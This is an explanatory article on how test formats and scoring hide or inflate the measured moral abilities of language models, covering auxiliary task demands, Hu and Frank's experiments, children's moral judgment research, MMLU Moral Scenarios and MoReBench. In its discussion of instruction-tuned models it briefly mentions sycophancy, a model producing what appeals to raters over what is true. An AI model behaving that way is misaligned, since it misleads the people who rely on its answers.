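# How test formats hide or inflate the moral abilities of language models

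## What is an auxiliary task demand, and what does it do to a moral test?

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots, learn from a very large body of writing to assign probabilities to the ways a text might continue. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security as fields where people now use the models to support decisions. Decisions in these fields often involve conflicts between moral values, so researchers test how the models handle moral questions. A typical test consists of short stories, a question about each story and a rule for scoring the answers.

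An auxiliary task demand is a feature of a test that creates challenges unrelated to the ability the researcher wants to measure. In a moral test, the score also depends on whether the model can understand the question, put its answer in the required form and sometimes write several paragraphs of prose. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to language models from research on children. The definition above follows their informal one, since they acknowledge that psychologists have no precise definition. The whole procedure for getting an answer out of a model (prompt, answer format, reasoning setting, scoring) is called elicitation, and any change in it can change the task demands.

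### One question asked in four ways

In *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt told children a story about Ethan, who wants to make his friend happy and sets out to give him a puppy. The shopkeeper puts a big spider in the gift box by mistake, and the friend is scared and upset. A researcher could get a language model's verdict on Ethan in at least four ways.

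| Format | What the model receives | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The story, then "Did Ethan do something wrong? Answer yes or no." | The word the model produces, or the probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
| Free-text answer | The story, then "What do you think of what Ethan did?" | The verdict that a person or a second model finds in the reply |
| Probability readout | The story, followed once by "What Ethan did was wrong" and once by "What Ethan did was fine" | Which of the two sentences has the higher probability |
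| Answer after reasoning | The story, the question and an instruction to reason step by step first | The verdict at the end of the reasoning text |

To answer the yes/no question, the model must take "something wrong" to refer to Ethan's conduct, even though the gift plainly did go wrong, and then give its verdict in one word. A one-word answer can't express the view that Ethan meant well but should have looked in the box. A model that generally tends to answer "no" will also clear Ethan, regardless of what he did. Researchers call a tendency to favor an answer because of its wording, label or position a response-form bias.

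Free text removes the one-word constraint but requires the model to compose an answer. The model can praise the good intention and regret the fright without giving a verdict. The person or model classifying the reply then has to guess, and any classification errors affect the score.

Both formats are metalinguistic prompts, meaning that the model has to report a judgment about an act. Comparing sentence probabilities removes that requirement because the model has no question to interpret. However, differences in how often people write "wrong" and "fine" can skew the result, as can the researcher's choice of sentences.

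Writing out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, gives the model room for intermediate steps, but the model must then keep a long text coherent and finish with a verdict that fits it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a chain of thought need not faithfully describe the process that produced the answer.

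### From probabilities to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context *c*, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, the software picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats. It can pick the most probable token each time, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. To score a ready-made sentence *w₁…wₙ*, a researcher multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, or, what amounts to the same thing, adds their logarithms:

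log P(*w₁…wₙ* | *c*) = Σ log P(*wᵢ* | *c*, *w₁…wᵢ₋₁*)

Each additional token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so long sentences tend to get lower probabilities than short ones. Hu and Frank averaged over tokens when their answer options differed in length.

The same model can give different answers depending on the procedure, as an invented example shows. Suppose that after the question about Ethan the next token is "It" (as in "It depends") with probability 0.35, "No" with 0.30 and "Yes" with 0.20, and that other tokens share the rest. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model hedges. If it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, the model condemns Ethan one time in five. If the researcher compares only "Yes" and "No", the model acquits him, because "No" has 60% of their combined probability. Hu and Frank make the general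 point that the distribution is the same whether the researcher uses forced choice or free production, but that free production can miss a distinction the distribution contains, because of the sampling method or because the relevant answers all have low probability.

An answer can place an auxiliary demand on a model simply by being an unlikely piece of text. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report a finding by McCoy and colleagues that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence but 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the cipher was equally simple in both conditions. Van Duijn and colleagues note that probability affects people too, for example when they overlook typos in predictable sentences, but consider a gap of this size far larger than robust understanding of the task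 would produce.

The kind of model also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, and a question about Ethan could plausibly be followed by another question about Ethan, as on a school worksheet. A base model's failure to give a verdict is therefore weak evidence about its grasp of the case. An instruction-tuned model handles the question better because it has been trained further to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes training on human feedback as a way to change a model's probability distributions so that its outputs come closer to desirable answers. But the tuned model's probabilities then also reflect the raters' preferences, and the same article mentions sycophancy, a tendency to produce what appeals to human evaluators over what is true. Switching from a base model to its tuned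 version therefore removes one demand but also changes what is being measured.

### Competence and performance

The idea that a test result may not reflect an ability is older than language models. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. For example, a tired English speaker may lose track of a long sentence while still knowing the grammar.

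In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities applied the distinction to morality. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, defines the terms in UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May uses lying as an example. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, so a competent judge's verdict should take the party into account. The verdict should not change with the day of the week, which makes no moral difference.

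In linguistics, the distinction between competence and performance mostly protects speakers from being underrated, since a slip does not prove ignorance. According to Freire and colleagues, Haas and colleagues use it mainly to avoid overrating models, because competence can often explain good performance in humans, but a model's acceptable answers do not justify that inference. Their definition also concerns why a model answers as it does, which a verdict alone can never confirm. A model that acquits Ethan may have responded to his intention or to the cheerful word "puppy".

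Not everyone accepts that the term "moral competence" fits. Freire and colleagues observe that if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it, whatever they score. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, instead look for a form of competence that behaviour alone can reveal. One of their conditions is that a model's verdicts stay stable when a dilemma is reworded. They gave nine leading models three simulated workplace dilemmas, each in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same. Changing the wording shifted the rate at which a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

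Wasson and colleagues tested another necessary sign of competence, transitivity. A judge who weighs values and finds act A worse than B and B worse than C must also find A worse than C. The researchers showed five models pairs of moral violations, asked which was worse, and read the choice from the probability of each possible first token (piece of text) in the answer. A single ranking fitted the majority preferences in 36 of 60 sets of choices. But swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of its breakdown, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

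The models may have no moral ranking, but sensitivity to position is also an auxiliary demand, and a strong enough position effect could hide a ranking that exists. When Wasson and colleagues averaged across all conditions, four of the five models did show a consistent ranking. The researchers regard it as an artefact because in three of those models it matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Averaging over both orders is a common remedy for position effects, and Hu and Frank use it. But Wasson and colleagues' average also pools six levels of severity, so we can't tell from it whether averaging removed a bias or created a pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they read each choice before any reasoning, and that models allowed to elaborate have reached different conclusions in other work.

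Psychometricians treat this as a problem of construct validity. A construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as moral competence, and a measure is valid to the extent that it captures the construct. Task demands are one of several things that make a score weaker evidence of the construct. Measuring the wrong output is another, and Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may be a poor guide to the moral reasoning that models need in practice.

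### Children who seemed to judge by outcome

Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about the demands of a moral test. In a study published in 1932, Jean Piaget told children pairs of stories. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) describes a typical pair, in which a well-meaning child accidentally breaks 15 cups and an ill-meaning child accidentally breaks one. Younger children said the child who broke 15 cups was naughtier. Piaget concluded that young children judge by outcome and only later by intention.

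The stories required more than moral judgment. Children had to infer intentions that the stories left implicit, then remember them while the story described the damage. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* points out that Piaget always gave the intention first and the outcome last, so the outcome was fresher in mind. According to the review by Nobes and colleagues, four studies from 1975 to 1980 tested these explanations. In two of them, children relied more on intentions when the story stated them explicitly, and in the other two, when the intention came after the outcome. Even Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), who defend a real shift from outcome to intention with age, grant that several studies with carefully controlled materials find sensitivity to intention at age three.

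The wording of the question mattered at least as much. *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, by Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, revisits two much-cited experiments, one by Helwig and colleagues and one by Zelazo and colleagues. In these, 68.7% and 80.7% of the children, respectively, judged whether an act was acceptable by its outcome alone, and none judged by intention alone. In one story, a boy wants to scare his friend with a tarantula but hands him a puppy by mistake. The experimenter then asked, "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" A sensible person may well say yes, because it is okay to give someone a puppy.

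In those experiments, 92% and 75% of the adults also judged by outcome alone, so the fault was probably in the test rather than in their moral judgment. Nobes and colleagues gave the same stories to 169 children and adults but, for half of each participant's stories, changed the question to "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?" The original question reproduced the earlier result. When asked the new question, children aged four to five gave intention and outcome about equal weight, and participants from age five to six onwards judged mainly by intention. This shift is more convincing because the researchers had also removed remarks about whether a character was nasty or nice, which should have made intentions harder to notice.

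In the follow-up, the experimenter refreshed each child's memory just before the moral question by asking what had happened, why, and what the character had tried to do, and corrected any mistakes. A second experiment also told children that the character had been careful. In both experiments, with 75 and 99 participants, even the youngest group now judged mainly by intention. Compared with the reworded question alone, these changes raised the share of intention-based answers about punishment but did not change answers about goodness and badness. Younger children also still relied on outcomes more than older ones. One can object that asking what Sally was trying to do, seconds before asking whether Sally is good, not only refreshes the child's memory but also hints that intention is what matters.

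The narrower dispute that remains is over what changes as children grow. Margoni and Surian hold that the moral concept is in place from infancy, citing experiments in which eight-month-olds preferred well-meaning puppets whether or not the puppets succeeded. They think what matures is executive function, the ability to suppress a salient but irrelevant response. Their opponents hold that the concept itself changes in the preschool years. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) similarly found that children can in principle take a character's false belief into account but often don't do so in their moral judgments, which they attribute to performance factors. Margoni and Surian themselves say that the infant evidence supports their view only on a generous reading, but it is much harder to deny that the older tests underrated children.

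### Masking, inflation and purity

A format masks an ability when it makes a model score below what the ability would allow. Piaget's stories masked children's abilities in the same way. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that the open-ended settings of certain moral benchmarks fail to draw out the full range of analyses language models can provide, and that claims of poor moral reasoning are therefore overstated.

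Inflation is the opposite error, where the format makes a model score higher than its ability warrants. If "no" is the right answer to 80 of 100 yes/no questions, a model that always answers "no" scores 80% without understanding the stories. A model can also score well by reproducing a familiar moral discussion from its training text, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

Researchers can look for either error by testing the same ability in two formats. The demand gap is the score in the low-demand format minus the score in the high-demand format. Hu and Frank measured such gaps outside morality and found that they were larger in smaller and less trained models.

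Hu and Frank prefer to call a low-demand test purer rather than more lenient, and they explain the difference with arithmetic. Larger numbers or more kinds of operation make an arithmetic test harder by requiring more arithmetic. Word problems or pictures change the task demands, even if the sums stay exactly as hard. These changes in presentation can lower scores, but they can also raise them, for instance when the content is familiar. In a moral test, the equivalent of larger numbers would be a case with more people affected and conflicting promises, and the equivalent of a word problem would be an instruction to answer with a letter such as B. A pure moral test can therefore be extremely hard. It can also produce lower scores than the test it replaces, if the old format rewarded a bias that happened to match the correct answers.

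A format's demands also depend on how the test is designed. Hu and Frank treat forced choice as less demanding than free production, but West and colleagues, whom they cite, found that models did better at production across a range of tasks. Hu and Frank suspect this was because West and colleagues had designed the answer options to include tempting wrong ones. A forced choice between two plain alternatives makes quite different demands from one with four clever decoys.

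This makes a gap between formats hard to interpret on its own. If a model acquits Ethan in free text and condemns him in a yes/no question, the yes/no question may be hiding an ability or the free text may be inflating one. Nobes and colleagues could tell that the question was faulty because adults failed it. Testers of language models have no agreed example of a model with mature moral judgment to use in the same way, and humans are an awkward substitute because a demand that is trivial for a person may be severe for a model, and vice versa.

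## Do demanding formats hide moral abilities in smaller models?

A gap between two formats is easier to interpret when researchers measure it in many models of different sizes. If small models lacked the ability, they should do about equally badly in both formats. Hu and Frank predicted that demanding formats would lower the scores of less capable models more than those of more capable ones, and their non-moral tests mostly supported this. The evidence from moral tests is more limited.

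### The original experiments

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (1B to 70B), which are the numbers adjusted during training.

One comparison tested models on two kinds of reasoning, using both production, the demanding format, and forced choice. In production the model wrote its own answer, while in forced choice the researchers compared the probabilities of ready-made answers. In the analogy task, the model had to continue a pattern in blocks of digits. In the reflective reasoning task, the puzzles had a tempting wrong answer. One example asks what a coat costs if a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right answer is $1.50.

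The other comparison was between metalinguistic prompts, again the demanding format, and probability readouts. In word prediction, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a passage's true last word, either directly or after asking it which word was most likely to come next. In the grammar task, they either checked whether the model gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs", or showed it both sentences and asked it to respond with 1 or 2. Hu and Levy had already found that such prompts can hide grammatical knowledge, but had not examined how the gap between formats changes with model size.

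For tasks scored right or wrong, the demand gap is a difference in log odds:

demand gap = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)]

Here *p* is accuracy in the low-demand format and *q* is accuracy in the high-demand format. Two invented models show how it works.

| Invented model | *p* | *q* | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.75 | 0.55 | 20 | 1.10 − 0.20 = 0.90 |
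| Large | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.20 − 1.73 = 0.46 |

The small model's gap is four times as large as the large model's in points, but only about twice as large in log odds. Log odds give more weight to changes near a perfect score, where few errors remain. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves a model's errors, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 removes a tenth of them. The two scales can also disagree about which model has the larger gap. A small model that scores 0.60 and 0.50 has a gap of 10 points, or 0.41 in log odds. A large one that scores 0.97 and 0.90 has a gap of only 7 points, but 1.28 in log odds. Researchers who claim that the gap shrinks with model size therefore need to specify the scale.

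Hu and Frank used a regression to test whether the effect of format changes with model size. This interaction between size and format was significant for analogies (z = 2.63, p = 0.009), grammar (z = 2.00, p = 0.046) and word prediction, where they measured the gap in log probability (t = 7.65, p = 0.005). It was not significant for reflective reasoning, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. The small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but had a much stronger preference for atypical answers that were neither.

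The Pythia models were another exception, as their gap stayed roughly flat across sizes. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because these models were trained on an order of magnitude less data. In the grammar task, the OLMo gap was fairly flat too, and neither family scored much above chance (50%) when asked to answer 1 or 2.

They also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. On both tasks, analogies and word prediction, the low-demand format gave better results earlier in training. The probability of the right last word quickly reached a high plateau in the direct readout but rose more slowly when they prompted the model for a prediction. The interaction between format and training time was significant on both tasks (p = 0.008 and p < 0.0001). Unlike the comparison between sizes, this one follows a single model, so differences between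 model families can't explain the result.

### How much of the gap is guessing?

Part of this evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, because guessing raises scores in forced choice but hardly at all in production. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with two options per question. Its expected score is *k* in production and *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 in forced choice. A weak model with *k* = 0.1 scores 0.10 in production and 0.55 in forced choice, a gap of 2.40 in log odds. A strong model with *k* = 0.9 scores 0.90 and 0.95, a gap of 0.75. The gap shrinks with ability, as predicted, even though neither model has trouble with the format.

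Hu and Frank computed their gaps from accuracy scores that weren't corrected for guessing, so guessing may account for some of the effect in the analogy task. It can't account for the effect in the grammar task, where a guesser scores 50% in either format, or in word prediction, which has no options to guess among. But the grammar result is statistically the weakest of the three. Its p-value of 0.046 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four tasks, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Word prediction is the most convincing case and also the task closest to what base models learn in training.

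### Later tests with newer models

The closest replication is much larger but covers only grammar. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) used 121,305 pairs of sentences across 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, and also asked the model to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which sentence was correct. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six model families.

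The table shows the direct score minus the score for the question, for the smallest and largest models in several families. The log odds are calculated from the average accuracies.

| Family and version | Sizes | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, base | 1B → 27B | 27.8 → 11.0 | 1.24 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 4, base | 2B → 31B | 30.7 → 1.2 | 1.43 → 0.09 |
| Qwen 3.5, base | 0.8B → 35B | 18.2 → 1.5 | 0.82 → 0.11 |
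| Llama 3, base | 1B → 8B | 26.2 → 26.4 | 1.16 → 1.26 |
| Gemma 4, post-trained | 2B → 31B | 9.2 → −6.2 | 0.42 → −0.38 |

In three of the four base families, the gap between direct accuracy and accuracy on the question shrinks considerably on either scale as models get larger. Nearly all of the change comes from higher accuracy on the question. In Gemma 3, direct accuracy rises by only 7 points between the smallest and largest model, while accuracy on the question rises by 24, from 50% to 73%. Masking would produce this pattern, since the small model already prefers most of the right sentences but can't use that preference to pick a number.

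Llama 3 resembles Pythia in the older study. Even its 8B model gets only 55% on the question, which is too low for the gap to have closed. Larger models in the same family do not always score higher. Among the post-trained Qwen 3 models, the 8B version scores 51% on the question, below the 1.7B version (56%) and far below the 14B version (72%).

The last row of the table has the opposite sign. The large post-trained Gemma 4 does better when asked than when Chen and Jumelet read its probabilities, mainly because post-training lowered its direct score from 86% to 76%. A direct readout is evidently not the least demanding format for every model. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a test of how emphasis affects the meaning of a sentence. Prompting worked poorly in small models and improved with size, and in the larger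 Gemma 4 models forced choice beat probabilities by a wide margin. The paper's explanation is that seeing two sentences side by side makes the criterion clearer. A prompt can therefore give a model useful information as well as make the task harder.

Two studies outside linguistics also complicate the role of size. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the lighter Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost equally on hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, at 89.3% and 88.7%, but diverged dramatically under constraints on the output format. Coping with a format seems to be a separate skill, which a score in a comfortable format does not measure. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that the better format depends on the task for nearly all the models tested. Models often did better on tasks built as multiple-choice questions when they picked an answer symbol,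 while they did better on text-continuation tasks when researchers scored the continuation itself. Researchers could write a moral question as either type.

### Moral tests: the trouble with two scenarios

A small model's poor moral score is not enough to show that the test format hid its ability. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) tested 28 models on moral cases, many of them clear-cut. Most models chose the action that common sense favors, but the six smallest, with 80 million to 6.7 billion parameters, were markedly more uncertain. They may have had a weaker grasp of the cases or more trouble with the question format. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the models on the same cases in at least two formats.

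A widely used benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), happens to allow such a comparison. It consists of 57 multiple-choice tests, one of which, Moral Scenarios, has 895 items according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios*. Each item describes two acts and asks in which of them the main character does something clearly morally wrong by ordinary American standards as of 2020. In an example from *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in Scenario 1 and in the suburbs in Scenario 2. Each of the four options, A to D, combines a verdict on the first act with a verdict on the second. The correct answer is C, which says that only the driving in the suburbs is wrong.

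Judging the two acts is easy, but the model must also keep the two verdicts apart, put them in the right order and find the letter for that combination. The letter C has no connection with racetracks or suburbs, and in most items the two acts are also unrelated to each other.

Open models did badly on this task, which looked worrying because the benchmark's makers had kept only scenarios on which at least four out of five people agreed. The researcher Corey Morris split each item into two yes/no questions. His post, *MMLU's Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn't Measure What You Think it Measures* (2023), reports that accuracy on single scenarios was "37% better" than on the original items. Morris concluded that the models had difficulty with the structure of the task, not with understanding the scenarios.

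Splitting the items was bound to raise scores somewhat, because a model no longer has to judge two scenarios correctly to get credit. Random guessing gets 25% of the original items right and 50% of the single scenarios. If a model judges each scenario correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets both right with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.75, that is about 0.56, so the scoring rule alone lowers the model's score by 19 points.

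Whether the arithmetic explains the whole effect depends on whether "37% better" in Morris's post means a relative improvement or 37 percentage points. The post's other results make percentage points almost certain. Llama-2 13B scored about 25% on the original items, so a 37% relative improvement would take it to only 34% on yes/no questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The arithmetic could fully explain a relative improvement if models typically scored about 53% on the original items, since a model with *p* = 0.73 gets 53% of the pairs, and 73 is 37% more than 53. But a typical score that high is unlikely, because Llama-2 70B did little better than 13B, and Moral Scenarios had the third-lowest accuracy of all the tasks for the open models Morris looked at.

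On that reading, the scoring rule can't explain the whole 37-point difference. If errors are independent, pairing lowers a score by *p* − *p*², which is never more than 25 points (at *p* = 0.5), so at least 12 points must come from elsewhere. Independence seems a fair assumption, as *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) describes the two situations in an item as unrelated, with different characters and contexts. For a model that went from 25% to 62%, the rule alone would give 38% on the pairs, which leaves 13 points for the demands of the format.

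The ranking of the models is further evidence that the scoring rule doesn't fully explain the scores on pairs. Squaring preserves order, so if the scoring rule were the only factor, a model that is better on single scenarios would also be better on pairs. Among the 13B models, Morris found a slight negative correlation between the two scores. Firefly-ziya-13B had the lowest score of its size on the original paired items, below 25%, yet on single scenarios it narrowly beat the 13B model that had done best on those items. All the 13B models scored about the same on single scenarios, so their order there may be mostly noise. But a score below 25% is hard to explain through *p*² for any model that gets more than half of the single scenarios right.

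### Two scenarios or four letters?

Morris then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-13B to find which part of the format lowered their accuracy. He kept both scenarios in the prompt but replaced the four lettered combinations with short statements about each scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched its accuracy on single scenarios, and Vicuna-13B recovered 63% of the accuracy it had lost. When the models instead gave a verdict on each scenario before picking a letter, accuracy was only marginally lower than with the short statements.

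Morris attributes most of the original loss in accuracy to the lettered combinations. That is plausible, but he does not say whether models that answered with statements got credit for each correct verdict or only for a correct pair. If each verdict counted separately, the scoring rule again explains part of the recovery. The version in which models gave their verdicts and then a letter is more informative, because the letter is right only if both verdicts are. If accuracy on that version was almost as high as on single scenarios, pairing the scenarios can't have lowered it much. Morris warns that the sample was small and that the results need further work.

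The difference between the two models fits the prediction that demanding formats reduce smaller models' performance more, if GPT-3.5 Turbo was the larger one. Morris assumes it had at least 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, but OpenAI never confirmed a figure. Even if it was larger, a comparison of two models is weak evidence for the prediction.

Other results from the same task show that the format can hide a large model's ability too. Llama-2 70B was barely above chance on pairs but narrowly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on single scenarios. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* tested a new prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, using Moral Scenarios because it was among the lowest-scoring MMLU tasks and left room for improvement. In a later comment, Morris agrees with a reader that the gap between single scenarios and pairs seemed to disappear with GPT-4. But he still found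 a large gap in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. Of the Gemini models he tried, only 2.5 Flash had substantially closed the gap, and a moderate one returned when he turned its reasoning off. He gives no numbers for these results, and Google does not publish the models' sizes, so his comment can't be used to separate the effect of size from that of newer training.

*Skin-in-the-Game* tested a prompting method that has the model consider a decision from the standpoint of several stakeholders. Parts of the method raised accuracy on moral tests by 15% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6% in the older Davinci model, and by less in Mistral-7B. If small models had the most hidden ability, they might be expected to gain most from better prompts. Mistral-7B's smaller gain is only weak evidence against their having it, because imagining several stakeholders and combining their views is also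 demanding, and a small model may be unable to use the help.

### MoReBench and the list of considerations

Models give only verdicts on Moral Scenarios, but on MoReBench they have to write an analysis. Scale AI describes MoReBench as one of the first large benchmarks to score the reasoning behind moral decisions. A panel of 53 philosophy experts worked on its 1,000 scenarios and wrote rubrics for them, which are lists of weighted criteria. A criterion might be whether the response considers a certain stakeholder, and its weight runs from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). Another model then judges whether the response meets each criterion.

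Scale Labs reports that models met over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those under "Logical Process", which cover integrating considerations and making reasonable trade-offs.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, the philosophers Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar object that the models and the experts did different tasks. The experts wrote rubrics listing what matters in each case, while the models wrote essays that were graded against those rubrics. Zhu and Lazar gave the models the experts' task, having each one write its own rubrics for 100 dilemmas. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that MoReBench uses, then checked whether the underlying point of each human criterion appeared in the model's rubric. The table compares the resulting "capture" score with the model's essay score on the same dilemmas.

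| Model | Points captured in its list (%) | Essay score (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 | 24.7 |

The average gap is 16.5 points for the three frontier models and 29.0 for the four small ones, and every small model has a larger gap than every frontier model. The pattern also holds when the scores are treated as proportions and converted to log odds. The average gaps are then about 1.04 and 1.46, but the largest frontier gap (1.23, for GPT-5.4) is only slightly below the smallest gap among the small models (1.25, for Qwen 2.5 7B).

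This is the closest result to Hu and Frank's from a moral test. A 3B model seems able to name four fifths of the considerations that philosophers listed, but seems to leave them out when it has to write an essay.

### Does a long list pass too easily?

The capture scores hardly differ between a 3B model and frontier models. Either small models can identify what matters in a dilemma nearly as well as frontier models can, or the measure is too easy to reveal the difference.

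The measure may overstate the models' abilities because each extra item on a list is another chance of a match. The prompt required at least 20 criteria, and the judge needed to find only one that made the human expert's point, even if it was phrased as a failure or a negation. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts an unrelated item 5% of the time, independently for each item. A list of 20 irrelevant items would then capture 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of the human criteria, and a list of 36 would capture 84%. In a related analysis by Zhu and Lazar, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case, compared with about 23 for the human experts. The judge could also mistake a vague item such as "Considers the interests of everyone affected" for many specific points, because it is relevant to almost any dilemma.

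Zhu and Lazar don't report the obvious control, which is to show the judge a list that the same model wrote for a different dilemma. If that list still captured 60% of the points, most of the 81% would be an artefact, whereas a score of 10% would largely answer the objection. They also report no control for the length of the list.

Some human criteria describe faults, such as advocating major action without public knowledge. An essay gets credit for avoiding the fault, but a list gets credit only if it names the fault. Lists are therefore the harder format on those criteria, and their advantage on the remaining criteria may be larger than the table shows.

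In the same paper, Zhu and Lazar also compared human and model rubrics for all 500 public dilemmas using a numerical measure of textual similarity, and found less overlap. Only 53.5% of the human concepts had a close match among the models' concepts. They caution that this measure is not sensitive to moral content and can miss a shared concern expressed in different words, so 53.5% is probably too low, just as 81% to 89% may be too high. They still found real omissions when they required the similarity measure and a model judge to agree. For example, in a dilemma about a music journalist deciding whether to celebrate a band whose singer faces credible allegations, GPT-5.4's list left out the point that the other members may be blameless.

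Even a perfect capture score would measure only part of moral reasoning. Listing considerations requires a model to notice them, while an essay also requires it to weigh them and reach a recommendation that follows. Zhu and Lazar likewise say that the list shows what a model knows and the essay shows whether it can organize that knowledge into a reasonable answer. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from a difference in ability, not from auxiliary demands. The low scores that Scale Labs found for integrating considerations suggest that this part could be large. The comparison supports the claim that essays hide moral knowledge in small models much more strongly than the claim that they hide good moral judgment.

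### Size, or an older generation?

The small models in the table differ from the frontier models in more than size. Mistral 7B v0.1, for instance, dates from 2023, and developers have since changed how they train models to write and reason. Size also doesn't have the predicted effect among the four small models, since Llama 3.2 3B has a smaller gap than Llama 3.1 8B.

Results from two newer small models suggest that a model's age matters more than its size. Zhu and Lazar also scored essays from Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 4B on all 500 dilemmas. The models scored 72.4% and 69.7%, compared with 70.2% for GPT-5.4 and 63.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 3.5 9B also scored slightly higher than the 397B model in its family (71.4%). The paper gives no capture scores for the two small models. If those scores fell in the same range as the other models', from 81% to 89%, they would exceed the essay scores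 by roughly 9 to 17 points for Qwen 3.5 9B and 12 to 19 for Gemma 3 4B, about the same gap as for the frontier models.

A 4B model can therefore write an essay that satisfies this rubric about as well as a frontier model's. The large gaps of the four older models seem more likely than not to come mostly from their training, including how much of it involved writing long, structured answers. This is compatible with Hu and Frank's broader claim, which is about less capable models and uses size as one practical proxy for capability. So testers can't use a model's parameter count to estimate how much a demanding format is likely to mask its abilities.

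### When the criteria are at fault

An essay can also score low because the rubric is too narrow, as Zhu and Lazar argue. They matched 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria that made the same or nearly the same point, and scored the same essay against both. The essays met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4%. One dilemma concerns a student who wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The human criterion requires that the response "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for a large, active dog. The model's version requires the response to consider the dog's welfare and whether dorm or campus life would suit the animal. The judge failed GPT-5.4's essay on the human version and passed it on the model's.

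MoReBench's instructions say that criteria should reflect what most good responses would include, not one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public human criteria against this requirement and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. They changed 44% of the criteria. Average essay scores for 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, and almost all of the increase came from the changed criteria.

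It is hard to say how much of the increase corrects an error. One original criterion required the response to explain that refusing medication leaves the therapist with an unclear path forward. Few good answers would include that, so failing a model for omitting it is unfair. The replacement asks whether the response addresses the practical implications of declining medication, which nearly any answer does. In the five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely, essays met between 94% and 97% of the rewritten criteria, so they barely distinguish good essays from mediocre ones. The rewriting may have replaced masking with some inflation. Models also did all the checking, rewriting and scoring. Two further judges from other companies agreed that the human criteria were the least general, but the judges may share a bias toward the broad phrasing that models tend to use.

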